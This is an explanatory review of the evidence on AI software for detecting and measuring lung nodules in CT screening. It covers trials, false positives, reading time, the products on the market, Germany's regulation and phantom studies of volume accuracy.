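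The gap of 407 to 31, which looks far more decisive, depends on how scans were chosen for the panel. The two counts add up to all 438 misclassifications in the study, so no scan appears in both. If the panel had searched every scan, and 35% of participants had a nodule over the limit, as in the UK trial described below, chance alone would put about ten scans in both counts. Faint nodules that are hard for everyone to see would add more. The panel therefore probably examined only scans on which the software and the radiologist disagreed. In that case, a nodule that both missed would count as a correct negative for both.

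An earlier analysis of the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial (UKLS) suggests that the number of readers affects how many AI misses are found. In *Abstract 180P*, four human readers and an AI prototype each assessed 1,254 scans, and two experienced radiologists settled the disagreements. Each scan therefore had five readings instead of two. The prototype correctly flagged 370 scans and missed 68, or 16% of those with a nodule of at least 100 mm³. These 68 were 5.4% of all scans, more than six times the rate in 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN. The scans and the software version also differed, so the extra readers may explain only part of the gap.

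The software still did better than the four readers. Its negative predictive value, the share of its negative verdicts that were correct, was 91.7%, while theirs ranged from 77.5% to 80.1%. (Two of the confidence intervals in the abstract do not contain their own estimates, presumably because of typing errors.)

A radiologist who makes a negative misclassification may have seen the nodule but measured it just under the volume limit or taken it for a lymph node. Software measures consistently, which gives it an advantage when a study scores readers against a sharp volume limit, but many of the nodules involved are just above that limit and harmless.

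The University of Groningen also lists a corrigendum to the 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN paper, which anyone relying on its exact counts should check.

### Missed cancers

Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*, compared the software's results on 1,252 first scans with a panel's readings and with confirmed cancers. The panel, which did not know the individual readers' results, called 815 scans (65%) negative. The trial found lung cancer in 31 participants in its first round. The software detected all 31 cancers but measured one below 100 mm³, so it classed that scan as negative.

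Lancaster and colleagues conclude that using AI as a first reader "does not lead to missed lung cancers". The University of Liverpool's announcement, as published in Healthcare in Europe's *AI shows potential for workload reduction in lung cancer screening*, goes further and states that the software flagged all the confirmed cancers for review. The paper's abstract contradicts this. With the software as first reader, no radiologist would have seen the 31st scan, and the person would have received a negative result. A radiologist might have noticed something suspicious about the nodule's shape, which is not part of a rule based on volume alone.

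One miss in 31 is a good result, but the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 17%. The negative predictive value of 99.8% for cancer, reported in the abstract, mostly reflects how rare cancer is. A program that called every scan negative would have had a negative predictive value of 97.5% on the same participants.

Balbi and colleagues (2026), in *Potential for AI as first reader in lung cancer screening*, ran a larger test on 4,104 first scans from BioMILD, an Italian screening trial. They counted every lung cancer diagnosed within two years, including those that nobody acted on at the first scan. Of the 68 people with cancer, the software gave 6 a negative result and human reading gave 7. The software may therefore be as good as a radiologist, although it missed 9% of the cancers.

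The third study with cancer outcomes, *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2026), screened 990 women in Sweden who were aged 54 to 74 and had smoked heavily. Two radiologists read every scan and could consult a report from Siemens' AI-Rad Companion. The protocol called for a repeat scan if a nodule's maximum diameter was at least 6 mm and for referral if it was at least 8 mm.

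The software failed to detect such a nodule in 23 cases and put another six in too low a category, which gives a sensitivity of 86%. The true figure may be lower, because the radiologists who set the reference standard could see the software's report, and a nodule that all of them missed would not count. However, the protocol treated all nodules alike, while the software measured only solid nodules and solid components. When Grundberg and colleagues reassessed the 29 failures under ESTI criteria, all would have been negative, so they suggest that the software's true sensitivity may be higher. But they reclassified only the failures, so the sensitivity with the same criteria applied to every scan is unknown.

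None of the 15 cancers treated by April 2025 was among the failures. This is weak reassurance, because a program that misses one cancer in ten would still catch all 15 about 20% of the time. The smallest was 9 mm wide, so these cases provide no evidence about smaller cancers. Another 14 women with positive scans still had no diagnosis or treatment at that date, mostly because they had small ground-glass lesions, which the software was not built to find. Some of these lesions may prove to be cancer.

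### Workload and false alarms

Lancaster and colleagues estimate that the software could remove at most 79% of scans from radiologists' worklists. This is hard to reconcile with a panel's finding that only 65% of the 1,252 scans were negative. To remove 79%, the software would have to clear at least 174 scans that the panel considered indeterminate or positive.

The trade summary *AI in lung cancer screening enhancing accuracy and reducing workload* explains that 67% was the minimum estimate and that the 79% includes additional negative cases from the trial. Raising the figure from 67% to 79% would take about 700 more negative scans, so the 1,252 scans must have contained proportionally more nodules than the trial as a whole.

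Other results for the same scans support a reduction in workload of about two-thirds. *Abstract 180P* calculates the reduction by subtracting the scans that the software flagged, 370 correctly and 59 wrongly, from the total of 1,254. That leaves 825 scans, or 66%, though the abstract gives 65%. In Jiang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Negligible impact of perifissural nodules in an AI-first reader workflow*, the commercial program marked a nodule of at least 100 mm³ in 431 of 1,252 participants, which also leaves 66%. The 79% may be a fair estimate for a whole screening population, but it assumes that the software would have cleared all the extra scans.

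The headline figures from 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN do not include the scans that the software wrongly called positive. A program can keep its misses low by flagging generously, so this is a serious gap. Four other studies give some idea of the number:

| Study | Scans wrongly called positive by the software | Standard | Scans cleared by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK trial, *Abstract 180P* | 59 of 816 (7%) | Consensus reading | 66% |
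| BioMILD | About 980 of 4,036 (24%) | No cancer within two years | 75% |
| Brazil | 136 of 632 (22%) | Expert radiologists | 65% |
| Stockholm PLUS | About 290 of 780 (37%) | Radiologists, by diameter | 49%, counting only correct negatives |

The BioMILD row is easy to misread, because a nodule can be large enough to need a repeat scan without being cancer. A fairer comparison is with human reading, which gave about 400 false-positive results in the same 4,036 people, less than half as many as the software. In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program*, the AI also cleared 11 of the 147 scans that the experts called positive.

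Grundberg and colleagues do not report false positives, so the Stockholm figure is calculated from their sensitivity and the 489 scans that the software correctly called negative. The figure is high partly because they used the software's longest diameter in three dimensions, which tends to exceed the diameter a radiologist measures on a single plane. They expect the volume limits in the ESTI criteria to save more work.

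*Outstanding negative prediction performance of solid pulmonary nodule volume AI* (Lancaster, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) found the same trade-off earlier, in scans from Moscow. According to AuntMinnie's *AI could speed up CT lung cancer screening*, the software's positive misclassification rate was 18.7%, against 2.1% to 8.8% for the radiologists. Its negative misclassification rate was 2.8%, within the radiologists' range of 1.4% to 12.4%.

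Jiang and colleagues found that lymph nodes caused few false alarms, although the Coreline program cannot recognise a benign node by its shape. Typical nodes along the fissures were the only finding of at least 100 mm³ in 24 of the 1,252 participants (1.9%), and none of the 57 such nodes was cancer. Most of the unnecessary flags must therefore have other causes.

Much of the case for AI as a first reader comes from one research network. The Moscow study lists Coreline Soft among its author affiliations, although *Abstract 180P* declares no conflicts of interest. Matthijs Oudkerk, co-lead author of the 2025 UK analysis, is chief scientific officer of the Institute for Diagnostic Accuracy, according to the University of Liverpool's *AI successfully reduces workload in lung cancer screening* (2025). The institute also took part in the 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN analysis. Oudkerk was also first author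 of the European position statement, which the UK panel's reference standard followed. These ties do not make the results wrong, but the BioMILD and Stockholm results are useful because they come from other groups.

### Filter, assistant or backup

These studies mostly compare software alone with radiologists alone. In the workflow they propose, software reads first and a radiologist reads only what the software has not ruled out, so a cancer is caught only if both detect it. In BioMILD, the software missed 6 of the 68 cancers and the human readers missed 7. Used in sequence, they would miss between 7 and 13, depending on how many cancers both missed.

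Similarly, in 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN, if the radiologists had read only the scans that the software flagged, and had read them as before, they would still have missed the same 12 referrals, and the software would have missed 3 more. In practice, they would see the software's marks and probably catch many of the nodules they had overlooked. Much of the benefit would then come from using AI as a concurrent reader, and using it as a first reader would mainly save time.

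In a study from Seoul National University Hospital, Meesun Lee and colleagues compared three ways of using AI to read scans of 366 people from a 2017 screening trial. The software, LuCAS-Plus from Monitor Corporation, acted as a pre-screener (a first reader), as an assistant during the reading, or as a backup that sent the radiologist back to a scan when it detected a possible missed finding. *What is the Best Use of AI in CT Lung Cancer Screening?* (Hall, 2025) gives the results.

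| Arrangement | Sensitivity for nodules in Lung-RADS category 3 or above | Mean reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | Not given by Hall | 164 seconds |
| Pre-screener | 62.9% | 143 seconds |
| Assistant | 64.8% | 161 seconds |
| Backup | 66.4% | 225 seconds |

Lee and colleagues favour the pre-screener. It had the highest specificity (90.3%) and the lowest recall rate (20.8%), and the differences in sensitivity were not significant. It was also the only arrangement with a higher net benefit than a radiologist working alone. Net benefit credits each true positive and penalises each false positive, so the result depends on how many false alarms one accepts to find one true case. The assistant and the backup led to more recalls but identified no additional people with cancer. However, few participants had cancer, so the study could easily have missed such a benefit.

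The pre-screener would have spared radiologists only 15.3% of the scans, far below the two-thirds in the UK trial, probably because of a different cut-off. A program clears few scans if it sends radiologists every scan with a suspected nodule, but it clears most scans if it ignores nodules under 100 mm³. A hospital that buys a "first reader" therefore needs to know the program's cut-off before planning its staffing.

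### Emergency patients

Unlike screening participants, who usually feel well, the 870 people scanned with ultra-low-dose CT in the OPTIMACT trial had come to an emergency department with suspected lung disease. The emergency radiologists reported any incidental nodule that needed follow-up. *An AI deep learning algorithm for detecting pulmonary nodules on ultra-low-dose CT* (2024) describes how researchers later ran a program from Radboud University Medical Center on the same scans and counted its marks on suspected nodules of 6 mm or more. Three chest radiologists judged the findings, and a nodule counted as real if at least two accepted it.

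| | Emergency radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 59 | 1,862 |
| Real nodules | 18 | 104 |
| False detections | 41 | 1,758 |

The software found nearly six times as many real nodules, but someone would have to dismiss about 17 false marks for each one. It made an average of two false marks per scan, although the median scan had only one mark of any kind. The false marks clustered in patients with major abnormalities, in whom infection or fluid can look like a nodule. According to *An AI deep learning algorithm for detecting pulmonary nodules on ultra-low-dose CT*, the developers trained the program on 888 scans from a public collection, which may have included few lungs as sick as these. Watanabe and colleagues also saw many false marks when they tested software on hospital patients in Yamanashi.

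The emergency radiologists were looking for the cause of a patient's breathlessness or chest pain, not listing every nodule, so they may have seen some of the other nodules and chosen not to report them. The chest radiologists reviewed only scans with a reported nodule or a software mark. At least 377 of the 870 scans had neither, so no one checked them for nodules that both the emergency radiologists and the software had missed. The reference standard was the opinion of three radiologists, so the 104 real nodules were not confirmed cancers.

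### Estimating cancer risk from a single scan

All the programs described so far sort nodules mainly by size. If a nodule is small, doctors usually wait for another scan to see whether it grows. Other software estimates the chance of cancer from the image, using the nodule's shape, texture and surroundings as well as its size. If this software were accurate enough, doctors could investigate a dangerous 7 mm nodule at once and leave a harmless one of the same size alone.

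Bodard, Baudot and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Size and Growth*, trained and evaluated an AI system on 25,709 scans, mostly from NLST. The system first detects nodules, then combines the scores of many small models to estimate each nodule's cancer risk. Thirteen of the 15 authors work for Median Technologies, which is developing the system.

Most of the results are given as an AUC, the area under the ordinary ROC curve. This is the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen person with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUC was 0.98 on 2,159 NLST patients held back for testing and 0.945 on 273 patients from other sources. It fell to 0.874 among the European patients, all of whom had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. This lower figure matters because screening programmes see many people with that disease.

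For patients whose largest nodule was between 4 and 10 mm, the system's AUC was 0.960, compared with 0.773 for radiologists reading the same scans. The gap is large, but only 11 of these patients had cancer. The full test set contained 19 malignant nodules in this size range. The system detected all of them but scored four too low to count as suspicious. This gives a sensitivity of 79%, though the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 94%. Three of the four low-scored nodules were attached to the lung's lining, where radiologists also tend to assume that a smooth nodule is benign.

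Even that estimate may be too high. Bodard and colleagues set the cut-off at the point on each test curve where sensitivity plus specificity was highest, but a hospital has to fix the cut-off before it knows who has cancer. The size range also groups 4 mm nodules with 9.9 mm ones, so the result cannot answer questions about the smallest nodules. The system ignores nodules under 4 mm, and the study excluded people whose only cancers were pure ground-glass nodules.

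On people's later scans, a single risk score from the AI system separated malignant from benign nodules better than the measured change in volume (AUC 0.992 versus 0.969). For nodules that grew slowly or not at all, with a doubling time of 400 days or more, the system's score on the earlier scan was about as accurate as radiologists' judgement a year later. For fast-growing nodules, radiologists did better with the later scan than the system did with the earlier one.

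A group at Radboud University Medical Center has tested a similar approach on scans from other countries. One study, described in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), analyzed nodules of 5 to 15 mm separately because these often need a short-term repeat scan. The researchers compared their model with PanCan, a formula that estimates cancer risk from features such as the patient's age and the nodule's size. Particle News' *AI model slashes false positives in lung CT screening* reports that, in this size range, the model had an AUC of 0.95 for cancers diagnosed within a year, compared with 0.91 for PanCan.

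The model rated 68.1% of benign nodules of all sizes as low risk, compared with 47.4% for PanCan, when the cut-off was set so that neither method missed a cancer diagnosed within a year. The difference amounts to nearly 1,600 of the study's 7,614 benign nodules. But the researchers used the study's own results to find that cut-off, so it might miss a cancer in a new group of patients. Siemens Healthineers, which sells CT scanners and nodule software, helped fund the study.

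The group also studied how much training data such a model needs. RSNA's *Model Predicts Lung Nodule Risk with Fewer Data* reports that Bogdan Obreja and colleagues trained a model on 16,077 NLST nodules and tested it on scans from a Danish trial. The model did as well with 80% of the training data as with all of it, and with 20% it came close to the accuracy of 11 clinicians. Obreja and colleagues suggest that developers now collect rarer cases, such as cancers in cyst walls, instead of additional ordinary nodules. Kellie Archer, a biostatistician at Ohio State University, cautioned that the result may not hold for other models.

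A good risk score helps patients only if it changes what doctors do. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* describes two studies, one with six American radiologists and one with six Japanese, that used 627 scans in total. In each study, the radiologists read every scan with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, the specificity of their screening categories rose from 57% to 63% in the American study and from 23% to 30% in the Japanese one. The radiologists' AUC rose by only 0.023 in each study, and the gain in the Japanese study could have been due to chance.

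## AI in everyday reading: a randomised trial and hospital records

A mark from the software can lead to a repeat scan, a biopsy or months of worry in a working hospital, but not in a reader study or a test on stored scans. Radiologists may therefore treat it differently in practice. The strongest evidence of how they respond comes from a randomised trial in Seoul. Several studies of hospital records were larger but not randomised.

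### The Seoul trial

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, studied 911 people who chose to have a low-dose CT scan as part of a health check-up between May and September 2025. Their average age was 62, and 57% were men. The researchers randomly assigned 447 people to have their scans read with AI and 464 to have them read without it.

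One of ten chest radiologists read each scan. According to AuntMinnie, they had one to 25 years' experience after specialist training, and they reported only uncalcified nodules of 4 mm or more. The software came from Coreline Soft, which also made the program used in the 4-IN-THE-LUNG-RUN analysis. It detected, classified and measured nodules, and displayed its results in the radiologists' usual viewing system.

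| | With AI | Without AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any nodule reported | 52.9% | 32.6% | 0.002 |
| Nodule in Lung-RADS category 3 or 4 | 16.9% | 10.3% | 0.03 |
| Follow-up CT advised | 15.3% | 7.4% | 0.04 |
| Reading time per scan | 187 seconds | 172 seconds | 0.23 |
| Lung cancer diagnosed | 0 | 0 | |

Radiologists advised about twice as many people to have a follow-up scan when using AI as without it. About two-thirds of the additional people with a reported nodule had no category 3 or 4 nodules, so under Lung-RADS they needed only the next routine scan.

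The P-values are larger than expected for differences of this size. A simple comparison of 447 people with 464 would give a P-value far below 0.001 for nodules of any kind. Hwang and colleagues probably allowed for only ten radiologists reading all the scans, and for some radiologists reporting more nodules than others. The result is therefore less certain than one would expect from the number of participants, since two or three radiologists who relied heavily on the software could account for much of the difference.

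In this trial, a nodule counted as detected if a radiologist reported it; no expert panel had to confirm it. Some of the increase may come from spots that the software measured at just over 4 mm but a radiologist would have measured at just under 4 mm. The radiologists also unavoidably knew when they had AI's help, which may have made them more inclined to report doubtful spots.

Nobody in the trial had a cancer diagnosis, so every category 3 or 4 result was, as far as anyone yet knows, a false positive. Counted this way, specificity fell from 89.7% without AI to 83.1% with it. This 6.6-point loss is within the 6 to 8 points that Geppert and colleagues found in older studies, and would mean about 66,000 more false positives among the 995,000 cancer-free people in their example. Schroeder's reader study had suggested that newer software might avoid nearly all of this loss, but the Seoul trial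 tested a commercial program in 2025 and found no such improvement.

### No cancers after seven months

Half the participants in each group had less than about 215 days (seven months) of follow-up. Under Lung-RADS, a person with a category 3 nodule usually has a repeat scan after six months, so many participants had only just reached their first repeat scan. A 6 mm cancer that doubles in volume every 400 days would still be less than 7 mm wide by then, and a doctor could easily decide to keep watching it.

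A cancer missed in the group without AI would have been even harder to discover, because there would have been no symptoms or early repeat scan to reveal it. So the trial could have recorded no cancers in that group even if radiologists had missed one or two.

The numbers were also too small. Because of the software, about 35 more people received follow-up advice. Even if each of them had a 2% chance of having cancer, which is high for small solid nodules, there would be about an even chance of finding no cancers among them.

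The extra findings could therefore be a gain if some are cancers that doctors can now treat earlier. They are a harm if all are benign, because people have had repeat scans, worry and perhaps a biopsy without benefit. A third possibility is overdiagnosis, in which the nodule is a cancer but would never have harmed the person.

A trial would have to be enormous to settle the matter by counting deaths. The evidence for CT screening itself gives a sense of the scale. G-BA's *Tragende Gründe zum Beschluss des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über eine Änderung der Krebsfrüherkennungs-Richtlinie* (2025) explains why the committee that decides what German public health insurance covers agreed to pay for screening. It draws on nine randomised trials with almost 95,000 participants. Over about ten years, 23 of every 1,000 people died of lung cancer without screening and 18 with it.

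By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 12,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Adding AI to screening can save only some of the remaining 18. If it saved one more person per 1,000, a fifth of the benefit of screening itself, the trial would need about 270,000 people in each group and ten years of follow-up.

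A trial that counted cancers instead of deaths would need fewer people. Suppose 15 in 1,000 participants have lung cancer, and radiologists find 12 without AI and 14 with it. The trial would then need about 50,000 people in each group, and would have to follow them for at least two years so that missed cancers had time to appear. It would also have to count late-stage cancers, because a larger number of early ones might reflect overdiagnosis. Fewer later cases of advanced cancer in the AI group would be good evidence of a benefit, without waiting a decade to compare deaths.

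A cheaper design would record each radiologist's verdict on a scan before and after seeing the software's marks. Under the same assumptions, a study of 10,000 scans would find about 20 additional cancers and count the extra repeat scans needed to find them. But radiologists who know they will see the marks may search less carefully the first time.

### From check-ups to high-risk screening

Screening programmes select people by age and smoking history, while the Seoul participants selected themselves. In a high-risk programme where 1% to 2% of people have lung cancer, about 9 to 18 of 911 participants would have it. No Seoul participant was diagnosed with lung cancer, which suggests a much lower risk, even allowing for the short follow-up.

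The trial's main finding, that radiologists report more nodules when software marks them, probably also applies to high-risk screening, since it agrees with the reader studies, many of which used screening scans. The size of the effect may differ because heavy smokers have more emphysema and scarring, which could produce more false marks, and because radiologists who expect cancer may already search more carefully without AI.

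The balance of benefit and harm is much harder to transfer between check-up clinics and high-risk screening programmes. Benign nodules are common in both populations, but cancer is more common in the high-risk group, so an extra follow-up scan is more likely to find cancer in a 65-year-old heavy smoker than in a healthy person of the same age. Eight more follow-up scans per 100 people might be worthwhile in a high-risk programme, but not at a check-up clinic if they found no cancer. The trial provides no estimate of how many cancers the extra scans would find in a high-risk programme.

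### Reading time in routine work

In Seoul, readings with AI took 15 seconds longer on average, but a rough calculation from the P-value suggests the true effect could be anywhere from 10 seconds shorter to 40 seconds longer. In Schroeder's reader study, AI saved 17 seconds per scan. AuntMinnie reports two explanations from Hwang and colleagues for the Seoul result: the software did not fit smoothly into the hospital's older computer systems, and radiologists may check AI's output more carefully when it affects a patient. The radiologists using AI also had more nodules to describe.

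A much larger study from Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, published in September 2026, found the opposite. According to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*, Jasika Paramasamy and colleagues compared 19,190 chest CT examinations from the year before the hospital introduced AI with 20,133 from the year after. After statistical adjustment, the median reporting time fell by 14.6%, from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes. The researchers estimate that this would save a hospital with 20,000 to 22,000 scans a year about half of a full-time radiologist's work.

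The two studies timed different things. The Rotterdam study measured the time from when a radiologist first opened a scan until someone authorised the final report, including any phone calls, interruptions and waiting. Its average saving of 3.1 minutes is longer than the Seoul radiologists took to read an entire scan without AI, so much of the Rotterdam reporting time must have gone on things other than looking for nodules.

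A before-and-after comparison also attributes to the software anything else that changed between the two years, such as staffing, report templates, computer systems or the mix of patients. Statistical adjustment can deal only with changes that someone recorded. Some of the detailed results suggest that other changes did matter:

| Examinations in Rotterdam | Change in median reporting time |
|---|---|
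| All chest CT | −14.6% |
| Read by chest radiologists | −25.0% |
| Read by general radiologists | −2.6% |
| Timed to the heartbeat (ECG-gated) | −41.1% |
| Emergency department | +7.1% |

The largest saving, nearly 12 minutes per examination, was on scans timed to the heartbeat. Doctors usually order these to examine the heart or aorta, so it is hard to see how nodule software could save so much time. The savings of just over four minutes on referrals from lung specialists and chest cancer doctors are more plausible, because nodules are often the main concern there. Chest radiologists may have gained more than general radiologists because they knew the software better or used it more. Hall (2026), in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*, notes that the researchers could not tell how consistently radiologists used the software. They also did not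 assess accuracy or how complex the scans were, so the faster reports could have been better or worse than the slower ones.

The time AI saves varies between hospitals. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography* covers two Beijing hospitals where junior radiologists draft reports and senior ones finalise them. Only one hospital had a lasting reduction in drafting time, and drafting may take longer at first while staff get used to the software. In a Lithuanian screening pilot, *The Lithuanian Lung Cancer Screening Model* (2025), a first scan took 8 minutes to read and report with AI and 10 without. The pilot's organisers expected this to raise a radiologist's daily output only from about 40 scans to 45.

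Larger savings would probably require using AI as a first reader, but none of the hospitals described here let software clear scans by itself.

### Nodules found by chance in six hospitals

The PINPOINT project covers people found to have a nodule on a chest CT done for another reason. Doctors often fail to follow up these nodules. Three academic and three non-academic hospitals in the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and Portugal ran software on every chest CT, as McNulty (2026) describes in *AI-assisted nodule detection could boost early lung cancer diagnosis*. Radiologists saw the software's marks while reading the scans and decided which nodules needed action under the British or Fleischner guidelines. A coordinator then tracked those patients through an online "virtual nodule clinic".

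Over an average of 14 months, the numbers narrowed sharply:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Had a chest CT | 65,344 |
| Software flagged something | 40,954 |
| Entered the virtual nodule clinic | 619 |
| Diagnosed with lung cancer | 10 |

The pilot found cancer in 1.6% of the 619 people in the clinic, but in only about 1 in 4,100 of the 40,954 people whom the software flagged. The subheading of McNulty's article gives the 1.6% as the share of flagged patients. The difference matters to a hospital considering such a program, because radiologists have to deal with the marks on every flagged person's scans.

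The pilot had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the ten cancers radiologists would have found without the software. Some hospitals also used the clinic more than others, so some people who needed follow-up probably never entered it. All ten cancers were at an early stage, which is encouraging but partly reflects which patients a nodule clinic sees. A patient whose scan shows a large tumour that has spread needs a cancer specialist at once and has little reason to enter a programme for tracking small nodules.

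The project continues, and *The PINPOINT project*, by DeepHealth, which supplies its tracking software, describes plans for 20 hospitals and 300,000 to 600,000 scans. McNulty says the researchers will compare the stage of the cancers they find with a historical baseline. More scans will make the result more precise, but they cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the coordinator or other improvements in care since the baseline period. *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis* (Lee, Borah and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem, because it compared activity at three American nodule clinics before and after they introduced AI. One of its co-authors works for Optellum, a company in Oxford.

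Radiologists in PINPOINT sent about 1 in 66 of the flagged patients to the clinic, but this does not show whether they were right to dismiss the other marks. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) also found that, at Massachusetts General Hospital, a program in clinical use frequently disagreed with radiologists' reports. To learn who was right, researchers have to follow the patients whose marked nodules radiologists dismissed.

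### The evidence behind products on sale

Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, reviewed the 16 lung nodule products on the market in January 2025 that had a CE mark, the approval needed for sale in Europe. They found 60 published studies and sorted them by the kind of benefit examined; a study could count under more than one kind.

| What the study examined | Studies, out of 60 |
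|---|---|
| Technical performance or potential clinical use | 13 |
| Accuracy of the software alone | 42 |
| Effect on radiologists' diagnoses | 15 |
| Effect on treatment or follow-up | 1 |
| Effect on patients' health or survival | 0 |
| Costs and benefits to society | 0 |

Only four of the studies tested AI prospectively, on patients as they came in, and 27 were independent of the company selling the product. Six of the 16 products had no published study. The search ended in January 2025, so the review does not include the Seoul trial or the Rotterdam study. They would add evidence on follow-up advice and reporting time, but still none on patients' health.

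Fourteen of the 16 products detect and measure solid nodules, but only two are certified for nodules next to the lung's lining, and none is certified for cancers in the wall of an air-filled cyst or inside an airway. Both programs that Watanabe and colleagues tested missed a cancer in the wall of a cyst. Antonissen and colleagues relied on the companies' answers for ten products and on public documents for the other six, so they could not check whether each function works well.

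### Germany's software requirement

Germany made such software compulsory for lung cancer screening before this evidence existed, through an ordinance that took effect in July 2024 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Verordnung über die Zulässigkeit der Anwendung der Niedrigdosis-Computertomographie zur Früherkennung von Lungenkrebs*, 2024). The ordinance's annex requires software that can detect nodules, measure their volume, calculate their volume doubling time and store the results.

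The ordinance defines the software as any computer program that helps a doctor read CT images by analysing the digital data. It does not mention artificial intelligence, so an older program with hand-written rules would qualify. It sets no minimum sensitivity, no limit on false detections and no standard for volume accuracy, although it specifies the scanner's rotation time to half a second. Antonissen and colleagues could confirm growth assessment in only 12 of the 16 European products, so three or four may not meet even the functional requirements.

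Under the rules, a radiologist must read the scan first without the software and then with it, so the software can be used only as a second reader. If the result calls for an early repeat scan or further investigation, a second radiologist at a specialist lung cancer centre reads the scan in the same two steps, and the two radiologists agree on a final verdict. This second check may prevent some of the extra follow-up that AI caused in Seoul. It would not catch a cancer that the first radiologist and the software both miss, because a second radiologist does not read scans with normal results.

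Public health insurance in Germany has paid for low-dose CT screening for lung cancer since 1 April 2026, according to *Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung mit Niedrigdosis-Computertomographie bei starken Raucherinnen und Rauchern* (2026), a guide from the KBV, the national association of statutory health insurance physicians. People aged 50 to 75 are eligible if they have smoked for at least 25 years and at least 15 pack-years, and still smoke or stopped less than ten years ago.

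Eight days before the programme began, Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments completed a preliminary report, *AI-unterstützte Diagnose bei Lungenkrebs* (Korzeczek-Opitz, Rüttgers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found only two screening studies good enough to assess, and could not establish a benefit or harm from either. They concluded that AI's general appeal was not enough reason to use it routinely. They also noted that AI cannot save time if every scan is still read twice, and estimated that the software costs a few euros per reading.

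The case for the German rule rests partly on measurement, since radiologists need software to measure volume and growth consistently. But the ordinance leaves each centre to choose a product, and Kicky van Leeuwen, a co-author of the review of CE-marked products, wrote on LinkedIn that centres have little guidance on how much evidence is enough or how to test a program locally. Her post, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?*, contrasts Germany with the Netherlands, where the breast screening programme plans to validate AI centrally before buying it. Hahn, May and colleagues (2025) propose a similar approach for lung screening in *Anforderungen an die Qualitätssicherung von KI-Modellen für die Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung*, with standard tests of sensitivity, specificity and volume accuracy on regularly updated reference scans.

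The German programme could also produce much of the missing evidence. Every radiologist in it already reads each scan without software and then with it, which is the cheaper trial design described above, applied nationwide. However, the evaluation data that KBV lists cover only the number of people examined, findings that need an early repeat scan, and findings that need investigation. They do not include how many people had cancer, or how often radiologists changed their assessment after using the software.

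## Phantoms and repeat scans: how exactly a small nodule can be measured

In a 5 mm nodule, the growth that doctors look for on a repeat scan may be less than half a millimetre, which is smaller than a typical voxel. A change of that size means little unless doctors know how much two measurements of an unchanged nodule can differ.

To find out how exactly a small nodule can be measured, researchers use phantoms, here artificial nodules in a model chest, or "coffee-break" studies, in which a patient gets off the table after one scan and has another a few minutes later. Nodules don't grow noticeably in that time, so any difference in measured size between the two scans is error.

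A phantom tests whether measurements are correct, while repeat scans test whether they are consistent. A program that overestimated every volume by 30% would do badly on a phantom but would still measure growth correctly. If a nodule grew from 65 to 82 mm³, the program would record 85 and 107 mm³, and both are rises of about 25%. On a first scan, however, the same error would put a harmless 5 mm nodule over the British threshold of 80 mm³.

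### Volume errors in a model chest

*Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* (2025), from Chongqing Medical University in China, tested four commercial AI programs and four radiologists on measuring artificial nodules in a model chest (CAD stands for computer-aided diagnosis). The researchers placed one to five nodules at a time, each 3 to 20 mm wide, among the model's vessels. Across 60 arrangements, they used 169 nodules (71 solid, 59 ground-glass and 39 part-solid). They scanned each arrangement at three radiation doses and reconstructed each scan in six ways, producing 1,080 sets of images with 1 mm slices. The table gives the average size of the error in volume, whether the measurement was too high or too low.

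| Reader | Standard dose | Low dose | Ultra-low dose | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferRead (Infervision) | 37% | 33% | 29% | 33% |
| Lung CAD (Siemens) | 16% | 13% | 12% | 14% |
| uAI-ChestCare (United Imaging) | 13% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| LungDoc (Shukun) | 26% | 33% | 29% | 29% |
| Radiologists | 13% | 14% | 19% | 15% |

InferRead and LungDoc each had an average error of about 29% for nodules under 5 mm. The researchers also report high errors for the smallest nodules with the other two programs.

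InferRead and LungDoc had even larger errors, 56% and 45%, for nodules of 15 to 20 mm. These errors probably had more to do with nodule type than size, because every part-solid nodule in the study was 15 or 20 mm wide and both programs measured part-solid nodules badly.

Surprisingly, three of the four programs had smaller errors at the ultra-low dose than at the standard dose, which was about 40 times as high. This may be because they missed more of the difficult nodules at the ultra-low dose, and missed nodules don't count toward measurement error. InferRead found 87% of nodules up to 5 mm at the standard dose but 76% at the ultra-low dose. The radiologists' average also leaves out the nodules they missed, and they found only 26% of nodules up to 5 mm on the ordinary CT images. The artificial nodules were smooth spheres, which are much easier to measure by hand than real nodules.

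Peters, Christe and colleagues (2023), in *Will I change nodule management recommendations if I change my CAD system?*, give a fuller breakdown by size. They tested InferRead and a conventional Siemens program on 326 artificial nodules. The table shows the average error, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Diameter | Solid, InferRead | Solid, Siemens | Ground-glass, InferRead | Ground-glass, Siemens |
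|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | +12% (21) | +3% (8) | +26% (45) | +81% (48) |
| 8 mm | +1% (14) | −3% (12) | +9% (11) | +28% (23) |
| 10 mm | −4% (14) | +2% (13) | +8% (14) | +21% (15) |
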